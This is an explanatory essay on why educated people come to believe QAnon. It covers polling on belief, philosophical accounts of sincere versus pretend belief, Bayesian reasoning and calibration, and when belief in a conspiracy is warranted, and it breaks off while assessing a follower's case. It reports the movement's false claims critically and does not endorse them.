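# Why capable people believe QAnon, and what that implies about reasoning under uncertainty

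## QAnon and the ideas needed to discuss it

QAnon is an American conspiracy theory and political movement that began on an anonymous message board in October 2017. Its followers believe that a secret ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers controls government, the media and Hollywood, and that Donald Trump is fighting to bring the ring down. A conspiracy theory explains events as the result of a group's secret plot. Such an explanation can be true, since people do sometimes plot in secret, but QAnon's central claims are false. Several well-documented believers are neither foolish nor ill, although outsiders tend to assume that only such people could accept claims so lurid.

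Jason Gelinas had a degree from Fordham University and had worked at large financial firms before he became a senior vice president on the technology side of Citigroup. He managed a group of programmers there and ran a project on AI. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *QAnon High Priest Was Just Trolling Away as a Citigroup Tech Executive*, he was married with children, lived in a comfortable New Jersey suburb, played recreational soccer and struck people as pleasant, except when it came to politics. Two friends recalled that he grew agitated whenever Barack Obama came up, and he told one friend that Hillary Clinton was at the centre of a global cabal of sex traffickers.

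In April 2018, while still at Citigroup, Gelinas registered QMap.pub, a website that collected the posts of "Q", the anonymous figure at the centre of the movement. He was its only developer. By mid-2020 the site was drawing 10 million visitors a month. That September two researchers at Logically, a fact-checking organisation, traced it to him. Citigroup put him on leave and later dismissed him.

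He probably believed in QAnon sincerely, though nobody else can be certain. Money is a possible motive, since he raised a few thousand dollars a month from supporters and dreamed of making the site his main job. But he seems to have been talking about the cabal before the site existed, and he told a friend that spreading Q's posts could be his calling from God. The income was also small for a bank executive to risk his career over.

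The Irish Times' *'I'm the meme queen'* (January 2021) profiles Valerie Gilbert, a Harvard graduate who worked on the *Harvard Lampoon*, wrote four books and narrated audiobooks for a living. She posted about the cabal dozens of times a day. The journalist Jesselyn Cook interviewed hundreds of people for a book about QAnon and families. In the Harvard Gazette's *Toll of QAnon on families of followers* (2024), she called it a misconception that believers have low IQs or are mentally unstable. She instead found people with some unmet need. Her interviewees are not a random sample, so the interviews cannot show how common capable believers are.

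### What followers believe and how they read the posts

Followers call the ring "the cabal" and count leading Democrats, film stars and financiers among its members. George Soros and the Rothschild family feature prominently, which repeats much older antisemitic stories. In some versions, the abusers torture children to harvest adrenochrome, supposedly a drug, from their blood. Adrenochrome is a real compound that laboratories have been able to synthesise since at least 1952. Followers expect that on a day called "the Storm", the authorities will arrest thousands of cabal members and try them in military tribunals, and that in "the Great Awakening" the public will learn what Trump has been doing all along.

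Followers have surrounded this core with theories about vaccines, the Kennedy assassination, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the shape of the Earth. Jitarth Jadeja, an Australian who followed Q from December 2017 until June 2019, said in an article carried by the Press Herald that the child-abuse story is "like the skin on the body of QAnon", and that he knew of nobody in the movement who believed only that story.

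The first QAnon post appeared on 28 October 2017 on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Its author announced that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested. The author also claimed to hold Q clearance, a real Department of Energy clearance that gives access to secrets about nuclear weapons. Other posters, with names like FBIAnon and CIAAnon, had already played the government insider on the same board, but only Q caught on. The posts, which followers call Q drops, soon moved to a similar site, 8chan, and later to its successor, 8kun. *Repetition, Rumination, and Determinism* (Bimo, 2026) analyses 4,966 of these drops.

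Who wrote the drops remains disputed. A tripcode, a signature that the site generates from a password, was supposed to show that successive drops came from one author, but outsiders cracked the password more than once. In 2022 two teams of forensic linguists concluded from the writing style that Paul Furber, a South African software engineer, wrote most of the early drops and that Ron Watkins, the administrator of 8chan, took over at the start of 2018, though both men deny it.

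Many drops were short and cryptic, and interpreting them became the movement's main activity. Followers called them "crumbs" that "bakers" turned into bread. A baker took a drop, or something Trump had said or done, and looked for a match in its timing, wording or numbers. The baker then posted an annotated screenshot for others to praise and extend. For example, on Father's Day 2018, Q and Trump each posted a holiday greeting a few minutes before one o'clock. In August 2020 Trump posed in front of 17 washing machines, and Q is the seventeenth letter of the alphabet. Gilbert, who said "I am really good at putting symbols together," found the same number in the dots on a domino-shaped ornament on the White House Christmas tree.

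The interpreters also added claims of their own. The website QMap presented the theory that a secret military tribunal had sentenced Senator John McCain to death, and that he had not died of brain cancer. Bloomberg Businessweek noted that Q had only hinted at this.

### From Pizzagate to 2026

Most of the story was circulating before Q. During the 2016 election campaign, WikiLeaks published emails hacked from the account of Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. Readers on message boards decided that the emails referred to child abuse in code, and that the abuse took place in the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington. This theory became known as Pizzagate. Soon after the election, a believer walked into the restaurant with a rifle to free the children, fired it, and surrendered when he found that the building had no basement. He received a four-year prison sentence.

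Pizzagate connected suspicions about elites that Gilbert had held since her student days. "The world opened up in Technicolour for me," she said. She had been a registered Democrat for most of her life and voted for the Green Party's Jill Stein in 2016. Jadeja had supported Bernie Sanders.

Q's followers began to appear at Trump rallies in the summer of 2018, and the movement grew fastest in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. By October 2020 Facebook had announced a ban on QAnon groups and pages. After Trump lost the election that November, Q posted only a few more times and stopped in December. Followers were among the crowd that stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 to stop Congress from certifying the result. Gilbert, who stayed at home, expected Trump to declare martial law on 20 January, the day of Joe Biden's inauguration, and arrest thousands of people, including Biden.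 Biden took office, but the movement kept many of its adherents, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

Q returned in June 2022 and stopped for good later that year, though some followers disregard the later posts and treat those of 2020 as the last. By 2022 the ideas no longer depended on new posts. Polls since 2021 have found that between about one in seven and one in four Americans agree with the core claims, though what these answers mean is debatable.

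Government accounts have since used QAnon's vocabulary. Matthew Hannah, a scholar of conspiracy theories, notes in Salon's *The long afterlife of QAnon conspiracy theories haunting American politics* that the Department of Labor in January 2026 and the White House in March both posted the slogan "Patriots are in Control", which Hannah traces to a drop of October 2017. *Even QAnon Hates Trump Now* (Sommer, 2026) reports that in June the administration promoted its orders on quantum computing with Q slogans and an imitation Q drop. Sommer thinks trolling was the most likely motive, and several prominent followers, by then disillusioned with Trump, took it as an insult. On 8 October the Pentagon's technology office posted a picture of Trump beneath a giant glowing Q with the caption "The Great Quantum Awakening", according to Raw Story's *Pentagon shamed after promoting QAnon imagery in Trump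 post* (2026). These posts don't prove that anyone in the government believes the theory.

Some people clearly still do. Three weeks later, in *The Battle According to Q*, Collmer (2026) assured readers of the Catholic magazine *Crisis* that Q's message still held. On the conservative forum Free Republic, foldspace (2026) opened the 524th in a series of discussion threads, *Q ~ Trust Trump's Plan ~ 10/01/2026 Vol.524, Q Day 3261*, by quoting a drop from March 2019. In it Q repeatedly tells readers to decide for themselves and gives them other advice, including to "be objective in your conclusions" and "open to following the facts".

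### Credence and Bayes' rule

The advice to be objective is hard to fault, and QAnon followers believed they were taking it. Explaining where they went wrong requires more exact terms than "objective", such as those of probability theory.

A credence is how likely a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The credence a person has before new evidence arrives is the prior. How far the evidence should move it depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects these quantities. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its negation, so that a credence of 0.8 makes odds of 4 to 1. Then:

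new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a claim H and evidence E,

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which implies that P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E). The same equation holds with not-H in place of H, and dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E).

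Suppose an old dishwasher leaks on about one evening in ten, and one evening its owner finds a puddle in front of it. A leak would leave a puddle there nine times in ten. On evenings without a leak, somebody spills water there one time in ten. The prior odds of a leak are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so the new odds are 9 to 9, a credence of one half. People often expect a higher figure. The puddle is strong evidence, but leaks were uncommon to begin with.

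If the owner then finds the hose damp, she applies the rule again, with one half as the new prior. But the second likelihood ratio has to take the puddle into account. If any spill big enough to make the puddle would also have splashed the hose, the damp hose adds little evidence.

People can easily think hard about the top half of the likelihood ratio and barely consider the bottom half. For example, Jadeja's favourite proof of Q was that Trump used a version of the phrase "tip top" at the White House Easter Egg Roll in 2018, about four months after a follower had asked Q online to get him to say it in a speech. Jadeja thought this was far too unusual to be chance.

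To use invented numbers, if the phrase had a 1 in 2 chance of turning up if Q really had influence with the president, and a 1 in 1,000 chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 500, enough to raise a credence of about one in a thousand to about one in three. In June 2019, with his doubts already growing, Jadeja came across a video compilation of Trump saying similar things on other occasions. If Trump talks like that every few months, the phrase had perhaps a 1 in 2 chance of turning up without Q as well. The ratio then falls to 1, and the phrase is no evidence for Q. Jadeja had heard Trump correctly but overestimated how surprising the phrase was. He told CNN (2020), "It was the worst feeling I had in my life."

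Bayes' rule alone would not have saved him. It is a way to combine a prior with a likelihood ratio, and someone who estimates either one badly will get a bad answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Reliability, confidence and calibration

The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is how often it produces true ones, which depends on the kind of question. A software developer's habits for finding bugs may be very reliable in code, but we can't infer from this how often the same habits give the right answer about whether a president's typo has a hidden meaning.

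A person's confidence in a claim is how high their credence in it is, and it can be high for good or bad reasons.

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone answers a hundred questions and claims to be 90 per cent sure of each answer, they are well calibrated if about 90 answers are right. If only 60 are right, they are overconfident, which means they rate their own accuracy higher than it is. A doctor whose diagnoses are right 95 per cent of the time, but who says he is only 70 per cent sure of them, is poorly calibrated even though his method is reliable.

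Good calibration doesn't guarantee knowledge, either. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Measuring a person's calibration requires many judgements. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of each of a hundred things should expect to be wrong about one of them, so a single confident mistake proves little. People can usually tell how sure they feel, but to learn how often they are right when they feel that sure, they need a record of past judgements and a way to check them.

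Jadeja says that when he found Q he was isolated, probably depressed and some 15 years into an unfinished degree. That makes him a weaker example of the capable believer than Gelinas, though he later founded a data analytics business. In Men's Health Australia's *An Ex-QAnon Follower on How He Fell Down* he said the experience had given him the humility to admit "that I could be wrong about something I'm so sure about".

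His remark touches on two questions. The first is what explains belief in QAnon among people who reason well about other things. Gelinas and Gilbert had good educations and felt sure of their beliefs, as do many people who have never taken Q seriously. The second question is what, if anything, these nonbelievers should conclude about the reliability of their own reasoning.

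## How many people believe QAnon, who they are, and whether they mean it

Estimates of how many Americans believe QAnon range from about one in fourteen to nearly one in four, mainly because pollsters have asked very different questions.

The longest polling series comes from the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), an American polling organisation, which began asking about three statements in March 2021. The first is that a group of Satan-worshipping paedophiles controls government, the media and finance and runs a global child sex-trafficking operation. The second is that a storm will soon sweep away the elites and restore the rightful leaders. The third is that true patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country. Respondents can completely agree, mostly agree, mostly disagree or completely disagree with each statement. PRRI counts those who generally agree as believers,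 those who mostly disagree as doubters, and those who completely disagree with all three as rejecters.

| Survey | Believers | Doubters | Rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| All of 2021 | 16% | 48% | 34% |
| March 2022 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| September 2023 | 23% | 49% | 29% |
| All of 2024 | 19% | 49% | 32% |

The 2021 figures are from PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs and Believers*, published in February 2022. The later ones are from PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021*, *Threats to American Democracy Ahead of an Unprecedented Presidential Election* and *Christian Nationalism Across All 50 States* (2025). The 2024 figure appears to be the latest for all three statements together, because PRRI's *2025 AVA Wave 4 Survey* included only the statement about violence. The 2023 peak may be partly due to one unusual survey, since agreement with the violence statement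 was 23 per cent that September but 19 per cent two months later.

PRRI probably counts some people as believers who don't accept the whole theory. Across 2021, 16 per cent of people agreed with the cabal statement, 18 per cent with the violence statement and 22 per cent with the storm statement, and PRRI classed 16 per cent as believers. If believers had to agree with all three, almost everyone who agreed with the cabal statement must also have agreed with the other two, which is hard to believe. PRRI seems to use something like an average, so agreement with two statements can outweigh disagreement with the third.

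Much of the agreement is also mild. In March 2022, 7 per cent of people agreed completely that the storm was coming, and another 20 per cent agreed less firmly. A year earlier the figures were 6 and 14 per cent, so nearly all the growth was in the milder answer. The scale has no midpoint, so someone who thinks a statement is about as likely to be true as false has to pick a side or skip the question. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster says. PRRI acknowledges this but thinks its statements are too extreme for it to matter much. That is a fair defence of the cabal statement but a weaker one of the storm statement, especially as PRRI's statements do not mention QAnon. A hopeful voter could take the storm to mean a landslide election, and a devout Christian could take it to mean the Second Coming.

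The violence statement has even less to do with Q. Agreement with it rose from 14 per cent in March 2025 to 20 per cent in December, while Trump was in office. In the December survey, PRRI also gave half of the respondents a version that replaced "true American patriots" with "everyday Americans", and 21 per cent of them agreed.

Some of the people PRRI counts as believers hold political views that make little sense for a follower of Q. In 2021, 26 per cent of them had a favourable opinion of Joe Biden, and 31 per cent had an unfavourable one of Trump. According to PRRI's *2024 AVS Post Election Presentation* (2024), 18 per cent of the believers who voted that year chose Kamala Harris.

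### Agreeing with a tenet and joining a movement

*Who Supports QAnon*, by Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, reports six polls taken between August 2018 and October 2020, four national and two in Florida. People rated "the QAnon movement" from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). The national averages were 21, 25, 24 and 16. Floridians gave the movement 24 in 2018 and 21 in 2020, only two points more than they gave Fidel Castro, whom many people in the state revile. The researchers concluded that support was low and was not growing.

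An average rating does not show how many people believe in QAnon. An average of 16 could come from 16 per cent of people loving the movement and 84 per cent hating it, or from everyone mildly disliking it. Enders and colleagues looked for a split into two camps and found none. When they asked people directly in the October 2020 poll, 7 per cent agreed or strongly agreed with the statement "I am a believer in QAnon".

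Researchers who asked about the QAnon movement instead of its doctrines had two reasons. First, QAnon has no official version, and followers can mould it to fit any new event, so a poll about a few tenets will always miss some of it. Second, followers behave like members of a group: they have an oath and hashtags, and many call themselves a "research movement".

Their 7 per cent and PRRI's 14 per cent, five months later, can both be right. Agreeing that evil people run the country is a much smaller commitment than claiming to believe in a movement that most of the press treats as dangerous or absurd. Many who agreed with PRRI's statements may not have known they came from QAnon. Pew Research Center's *QAnon’s conspiracy theories have seeped into U.S. politics* reports that about three-quarters of American adults had heard or read nothing about QAnon in early 2020, and just over half still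 hadn't that September. On the other hand, some committed followers may dislike the label and think of themselves as researchers, in which case 7 per cent is too low.

Stable support in one series and growth in the other are also compatible, because PRRI's first survey came after the last poll by Enders and colleagues. Seven per cent is probably the better estimate of how many people follow Q, because PRRI's figure also includes a larger number of people who are willing to think the worst of elites.

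### Education, party and personality

Believers have less formal education, on average, than other Americans. Of the believers PRRI surveyed in 2021, 57 per cent had not gone beyond high school and 14 per cent had a four-year degree. When PRRI held party, ideology, religion and other traits constant, the odds of being a believer were still nearly four times as high for people with at most a high school education as for people with a postgraduate degree.

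The Skeptic Research Center's *Who Endorses Conspiracy Theories about Government Elites* (2022) reports a similar pattern among 3,073 adults surveyed in summer 2021. Agreement with the cabal statement fell steadily as education rose and was lowest among people with graduate degrees. Degrees are only a rough sign of ability, which psychologists measure more directly with tests of reasoning.

The two organisations' surveys disagree about whether belief differs by party. The Skeptic Research Center found that 19 per cent of Democrats and 19 per cent of Republicans agreed with the cabal statement. PRRI's *Understanding QAnon’s Connection to American Politics, Religion, and Media Consumption* reports that 8 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans agreed with the same statement in March 2021. PRRI's result deserves more weight because PRRI interviewed more than 19,000 people over the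 year, mostly from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling postal addresses, and has found a party gap repeatedly. In 2023, it classed 29 per cent of Republicans and 14 per cent of Democrats as believers, and the figure for Democrats was double that of March 2021. Trust in far-right television news predicted belief even better than party did.

Enders and colleagues found that people who called themselves strong partisans or extreme ideologues, on either side, felt warmer towards QAnon than people in the middle did, but by at most 5 points out of 100. Personality mattered more. Support for QAnon had a correlation of 0.41 with the "dark triad" of antisocial traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.40 with a willingness to share false information online, 0.34 with acceptance of political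 violence and 0.26 with a general tendency to see conspiracies behind events.

The researchers then put these traits into one statistical model, along with education, age and other background characteristics. Going from the lowest to the highest dark triad score raised the predicted rating of QAnon by 23 points. The increase was 19 points for sharing false information and 10 for conspiracy thinking, while acceptance of violence no longer made a clear difference.

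These correlations do not show that the typical believer is a narcissist or a psychopath. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in ratings (0.41 squared). The ratings measure warmth towards the movement, and most people who gave them were not believers. Careless respondents may also inflate the correlations, since someone who picks high numbers throughout a questionnaire will appear narcissistic, violent and warm towards QAnon.

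### How many capable believers there are

PRRI found that 16 per cent of American adults, or around 41 million people, were believers. Fourteen per cent of those believers had at least a four-year degree, which is about 5.7 million people on these figures. The margin of error for PRRI's sample of believers is 2.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 4.8 to 6.7 million if everything else is correct.

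The 14 per cent is the share of believers who were graduates, which is easy to confuse with the share of graduates who were believers. If 41 million is 16 per cent of adults, there were about 256 million adults. If a third of them, about 85 million, had a four-year degree, then about 7 per cent of graduates were believers, compared with about 21 per cent of other adults.

The estimate is considerably lower after allowing for doubts about the measurement. If only 7 per cent of adults are believers, that is about 18 million people. If 14 per cent of them have degrees, which is a guess, about 2.5 million are graduates.

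False positives distort the number of graduate believers proportionally more than the total. Suppose 4 per cent of people, whatever their education, count as believers only because they misread the questions, clicked at random or were joking. Removing them cuts PRRI's total by a quarter, from 41 million to 31 million, but cuts the number of graduates by more than half, from 5.7 million to 2.3 million, because a smaller share of graduates counted as believers to begin with. Errors at this rate could account for all the graduates in the lower figure of 2.5 million.

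These surveys alone therefore can't show that there are millions of capable believers. There are at least some, including Gelinas, who built a website for the movement, and Gilbert, who posted about it dozens of times a day. The evidence for their belief is what they did, rather than a survey answer they might have given by mistake. Capable believers are a minority of believers, possibly a small one, but their existence still needs explaining.

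### Jokes, loyalty and improvised answers

The 4 per cent figure comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who jokingly proposed a "lizardman constant", the share of people who will reliably tell a pollster that lizardmen rule the world. He thought most of them were trolling. The philosopher Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, doubts that the share of joke answers is constant. He thinks it depends on the question and on who is answering, and that it can be much higher than 4 per cent. Surveys are often dull, and many people take them only to earn a little money, so some may give joke answers to amuse themselves.

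Trolling might also explain part of what Enders and colleagues found, because people who admit to spreading false information online are presumably more likely than others to give false answers for amusement.

Other people show support for their side by giving answers they do not believe, which researchers call expressive responding. It is hard to detect. Researchers usually pay some partisans for correct answers and see if their accuracy improves. But as Levy points out, someone who wants the money may report what they expect the researcher to regard as true.

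Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks published a cleaner test in 2018. They showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Trump's and Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's inauguration, although that crowd was plainly smaller. They could see the correct answer without any background knowledge, so they are very unlikely to have believed the one they gave. Levy, who later replicated the experiment with a colleague, considers the result extremely strong evidence of insincerity.

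He also takes it as a reason to doubt people who say they believe in QAnon. It is uncertain how far the result applies to QAnon, because people can't check whether the cabal exists by comparing two photographs, and they can be sincerely wrong about it. Loyalty to Trump is also unlikely to explain why Democrats, who made up 19 per cent of PRRI's believers in 2021, say they believe.

Many respondents come up with an answer on the spot, rather than joking or showing loyalty. Someone who has never thought about a question and wants to get on with the survey will often choose whichever option fits the first thing that comes to mind. Levy gives the example of the claim that Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia. A respondent may be hearing it for the first time, and may answer by considering whether it is the sort of thing Clinton would do.

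PRRI probably collected many answers like this, since about half of Americans had still not heard of QAnon six months before its first survey. PRRI classifies people as believers partly because they agree that patriots may have to resort to violence. Yet when it asked in late 2021 whether it might be necessary to commit an act of violence to save the country, only 17 per cent of believers agreed. The second question may have felt more personal, but people with a settled view would have answered more consistently.

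An improvised answer can still report a real belief. Most people have never considered whether their dentist has been to the Moon, but they believe she hasn't, because it follows from other things they believe. It is more doubtful that an answer reports a real belief when the person's existing opinions didn't settle the matter and the pollster's question made them think the story might have some truth to it. Levy argues that such people did not have the belief before they were asked.

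### Can someone be wrong about what they believe?

None of this applies to people who spend their evenings decoding Q drops. Some philosophers argue that even many of these followers do not believe the theory, but mistakenly think they do.

The argument starts with the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who compared beliefs to maps by which we steer. If he was right, people should revise a belief when the evidence changes and act on it when it matters. Many conspiracy theorists seem to do neither. Someone who really thought that children were captive beneath a pizzeria would surely try to get them out, but almost no one who shared that story did.

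Levy discusses several explanations. Hugo Mercier and Marianna Ganapini argue that people profess the theory to signal that they belong to a group or are committed to its cause. In their view, these people do not actually believe the theory, so there is no reason to expect them to respond to evidence against it or act on it. An outlandish claim may be a better signal than a sensible one because outsiders would be embarrassed to repeat it. Other philosophers agree about the signalling but think the beliefs are real. They can explain why evidence does not change believers' minds, but have more trouble explaining why believers do not act on their beliefs.

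Levy himself proposes that some followers have mistaken their imaginings for beliefs, a state he calls a "shmelief". It begins as a game in which the player pretends that the world contains a cabal and a hero. The game is fun and casts the player's own side as the good guys. Over time the player becomes absorbed and forgets that it was a game.

Children stop pretending easily. They will serve play-dough cookies at a pretend tea party, but the pretense ends if an adult takes a real bite. Levy thinks QAnon followers are harder to bring out of their fantasy because other followers endorse it, and because the people who contradict it are mostly ones the followers already distrust.

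Introspection does not help much either. Suppose a follower wonders whether she really believes that leading Democrats kill children in Satanic rituals. She thinks of the evidence she would offer, for example that some Democrats are openly atheist. She does believe that, with good reason, so she is satisfied and goes back to the claim about rituals. Levy compares this to a motte-and-bailey castle. When enemies attacked, the defenders left the pleasant but exposed courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) until it was safe to return.

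Sebastian Dieguez, who has developed the idea of shmeliefs most fully, regards many conspiracy theorists as fans of a theory who do not believe it. Levy thinks shmeliefs are less common than some of his colleagues suppose, because people often fail to act on genuine beliefs when they cannot see what follows from them. A layperson can believe in evolution and still misunderstand how viruses change, and a Catholic can believe in the Trinity and leave its implications to theologians. Inaction is evidence against belief only when the person can plainly see what the belief requires. Levy thinks Pizzagate meets this condition, because anyone who believed it would know that the children needed rescuing.

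It is less clear that sincere belief in QAnon would lead people to act. Its followers think that Trump is already dealing with the problem and that the arrests are coming, so a sincere believer has good reason to wait. Gilbert stayed at home in January 2021 and expected Trump to declare martial law, which is consistent with believing every word of the theory. People also fail to act on things they undoubtedly believe. Many who know that malaria kills hundreds of thousands of children a year have never given money to prevent it.

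Some people did act on the story, and suffered greatly for it. The man who took a rifle to Comet Ping Pong went to prison. He had surrendered after seeing that there was no basement, responding to the evidence as someone who really believed the story should. Jadeja took much longer, but he gave Q up after learning that his favourite proof was worthless. He found the discovery agonising, which is hard to explain if he had only been playing a game.

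Levy accepts that some followers sincerely believe QAnon, and he thinks too many have lost too much for all of them to be knowingly pretending. But he counts some of those who invaded the Capitol as shmelievers, who imagine the theory is true rather than believe it. This weakens his distinction, because an imagining that can lead someone to riot guides their actions much as a belief would. Levy can still point to how shmelievers handle evidence, which he thinks they treat playfully, but that leaves only a small difference between them and believers.

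People who suffered serious consequences for their actions did not necessarily believe the whole theory, either. Someone who went to prison for storming the Capitol may have been convinced that the election was stolen without ever thinking about adrenochrome.

Levy warns against assuming that QAnon is too absurd for anyone to believe, because people differ widely in what they find plausible, and true stories can be improbable too. He asks how likely it was, beforehand, that 19 men would manage to hijack four planes and destroy the Twin Towers with two of them. He doesn't find this true account obviously more plausible on its face than the theory that somebody demolished the towers with explosives.

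## When it is reasonable to believe in a conspiracy

Al-Qaeda planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 in secret, so the accepted account of them describes a conspiracy. Whether that makes the account a conspiracy theory depends on the definition.

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event that gives a significant causal role to a fairly small group of people acting in secret. The conspirators need not be all-powerful, and they act in secret because other people would stop them if they knew. This neutral definition leaves open whether a theory is true and whether anyone has good reason to believe it. It covers al-Qaeda's plot, Guy Fawkes's attempt to blow up Parliament in 1605, and QAnon. Cassam (2023), in *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, quotes the philosopher Charles Pigden, who accepts that on this definition every politically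 and historically literate person is "a big-time conspiracy theorist".

Cassam thinks a definition with that result misses what people mean by the term. He prefers to define conspiracy theories as speculative, contrary to received wisdom, extravagantly convoluted, mostly the work of amateurs, and "self-sealing", meaning that believers treat evidence against the theory as the conspirators' doing.

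Napolitano (2021) argues in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* that the fault lies with the believer. She defines a conspiracy theory as a belief in a conspiracy that the believer would keep despite any evidence they might ordinarily meet, because they would blame all of it on a cover-up. The same story can therefore be a conspiracy theory for one person and an ordinary mistake for another. Jitarth Jadeja gave up Q after watching a compilation of Trump's remarks, so by this definition his belief was not a conspiracy theory, at least by that stage.

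Her definition makes every conspiracy theory irrational, since beliefs about what happens in the world ought to respond to evidence. But this means nobody can use the label "conspiracy theory" to argue that QAnon is irrational. Before applying it, they would have to show that QAnon's followers ignore all counterevidence, which would already show that the belief is irrational. A definition that requires conspiracy theories to be false has the same problem, because people would have to know that QAnon was false before they could call it one. The neutral definition is therefore more useful to someone still trying to find out whether a theory is true.

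### Suspecting the class or judging the case

Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class. Generalists, including Cassam and Napolitano, think they do, while particularists, including Pigden and M R. X. Dentith, think people should judge each theory on its own evidence. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) trace the dispute to the two sides' different definitions, and *Genuine Generalism* calls it "merely verbal" as it stands. Suspecting the whole class is easy to justify if "conspiracy theory" covers only theories with the defects on Cassam's list, but silly if the term also covers the Gunpowder Plot.

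Cassam's list helps in judging a new theory that nobody has checked, because some of the defects are visible before anyone looks into the details. His example is Richard Popkin, an eminent historian of philosophy who wrote a book proposing a conspiracy behind the assassination of President Kennedy. Popkin had no inside source and no expertise in forensic pathology or ballistics, so his scholarship gave readers little reason to trust him about bullet wounds.

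In terms of Bayes' rule, generalists recommend a low prior, while particularists insist that people work out the likelihood ratio. Both are necessary. Cassam himself says that one can start out suspicious and still examine the case. *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories* (Noordhof, 2025) defends a similar middle position, on which four features count against any theory that has them.

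Cassam makes an exception for *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a 1903 forgery that purports to record a Jewish plan for world domination. He thinks it deserves contempt rather than evaluation, and he notes that QAnon draws on the same antisemitic tradition. But people can dismiss the *Protocols* quickly today partly because investigators proved long ago that it was a forgery, so a particularist could say that it has already been evaluated.

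### True conspiracies and growing distrust

Some theories that sounded paranoid were true. In June 1972, men working for Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, and the White House spent the next two years hiding its part. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme to infiltrate and sabotage political groups. As *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* recounts, activists calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI exposed the programme by stealing files from an FBI office and passing them to the press.

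Keeley looked for a feature that would separate theories like these from unwarranted ones. Unwarranted theories typically contradict an official account, attribute evil intentions to the plotters, connect events that seem unrelated and concern well-guarded secrets. They also rely on what he calls errant data, facts that the official account leaves unexplained or that seem to contradict it. He admits that Watergate has all five features. Errant data are also a poor guide because some reports about any event are wrong, and even a perfect theory would not fit those.

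Keeley also does not object to believers explaining away some of the evidence against their theory. Nixon did obstruct the Watergate investigators, and anyone who had dropped the theory at the first denial would have been mistaken.

Keeley objects to the way an unwarranted theory develops. He discusses the claim that federal agents knew in advance about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, failed to stop it and covered up their failure. At first the plot needs only a few agents and their superiors. Then the FBI investigates and reports no such plot, so the believer has to include the FBI. Reporters find nothing either, so the believer has to include them too. Each group added to the plot makes the theory less probable. Eventually the believer distrusts so many sources that there are no grounds left for believing much of anything.

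Suspicion of a conspiracy became easier to justify as Watergate went on, because a Senate committee, the courts and finally Nixon's own tape recordings supported it. COINTELPRO is a harder case because for years nobody outside the FBI had the documents. But an activist who suspected it in 1968 had to distrust only one agency, which had both the motive and the means, and could therefore reasonably have given the theory moderate credence.

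QAnon developed in the way Keeley describes. Pizzagate began with accusations about a campaign chairman and a restaurant, but three years later followers had to believe in a cabal that controlled the government, the media and Hollywood. They still relied on the media to quote Trump accurately, because they needed his exact words to decode.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies on behalf of conspiracy theorists that editors may suppress a story they consider too damaging, and that junior staff may not know what their organisation is doing. Both do happen. Keeley says that people can only follow a theory over time and judge when it demands "more skepticism than we can stomach". He doesn't give a figure for how much distrust is too much.

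### A careful person's case for QAnon

QAnon's own literature tries to meet the demand for evidence. Current Affairs' *QAnon and the Fragility of Truth* quotes a followers' handbook, *QAnon: An Invitation to the Great Awakening*, which concedes that the story is easy to dismiss and promises proofs. A careful follower might put the case like this:

1. Powerful people have sexually abused children, and others have helped them escape justice.
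2. Governments and other institutions have lied about serious wrongdoing.
3. Q's posts matched later events too often for it to be chance.
4. So Q has inside knowledge, and the cabal that Q describes is probably real.

The first premise is true. Jeffrey Epstein, a financier with many famous friends, pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to two prostitution charges, one involving a minor. Federal prosecutors had agreed not to charge him, and they kept the agreement from his victims. Prosecutors in New York charged him with sex trafficking in July 2019, and he died in his cell on 10 August. In 2021 a jury convicted his associate Ghislaine Maxwell of helping him recruit and abuse teenage girls.

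The second premise is also true. COINTELPRO is one example, and the Tuskegee study is another. From 1932 to 1972, US Public Health Service doctors observed African American men with syphilis, deceived them about their illness, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure.

Someone who learns these facts should think it more likely that other powerful people are hiding abuse, and should give less weight to official denials. But Epstein's crimes are hardly more probable if QAnon is true than if it is false, because a rich man can abuse girls and hire good lawyers without belonging to a Satanic ring. Some details also fit QAnon badly. Epstein socialised with Trump as well as Bill Clinton. His crimes first came to light through his victims and ordinary police officers, rather than through a secret military operation.

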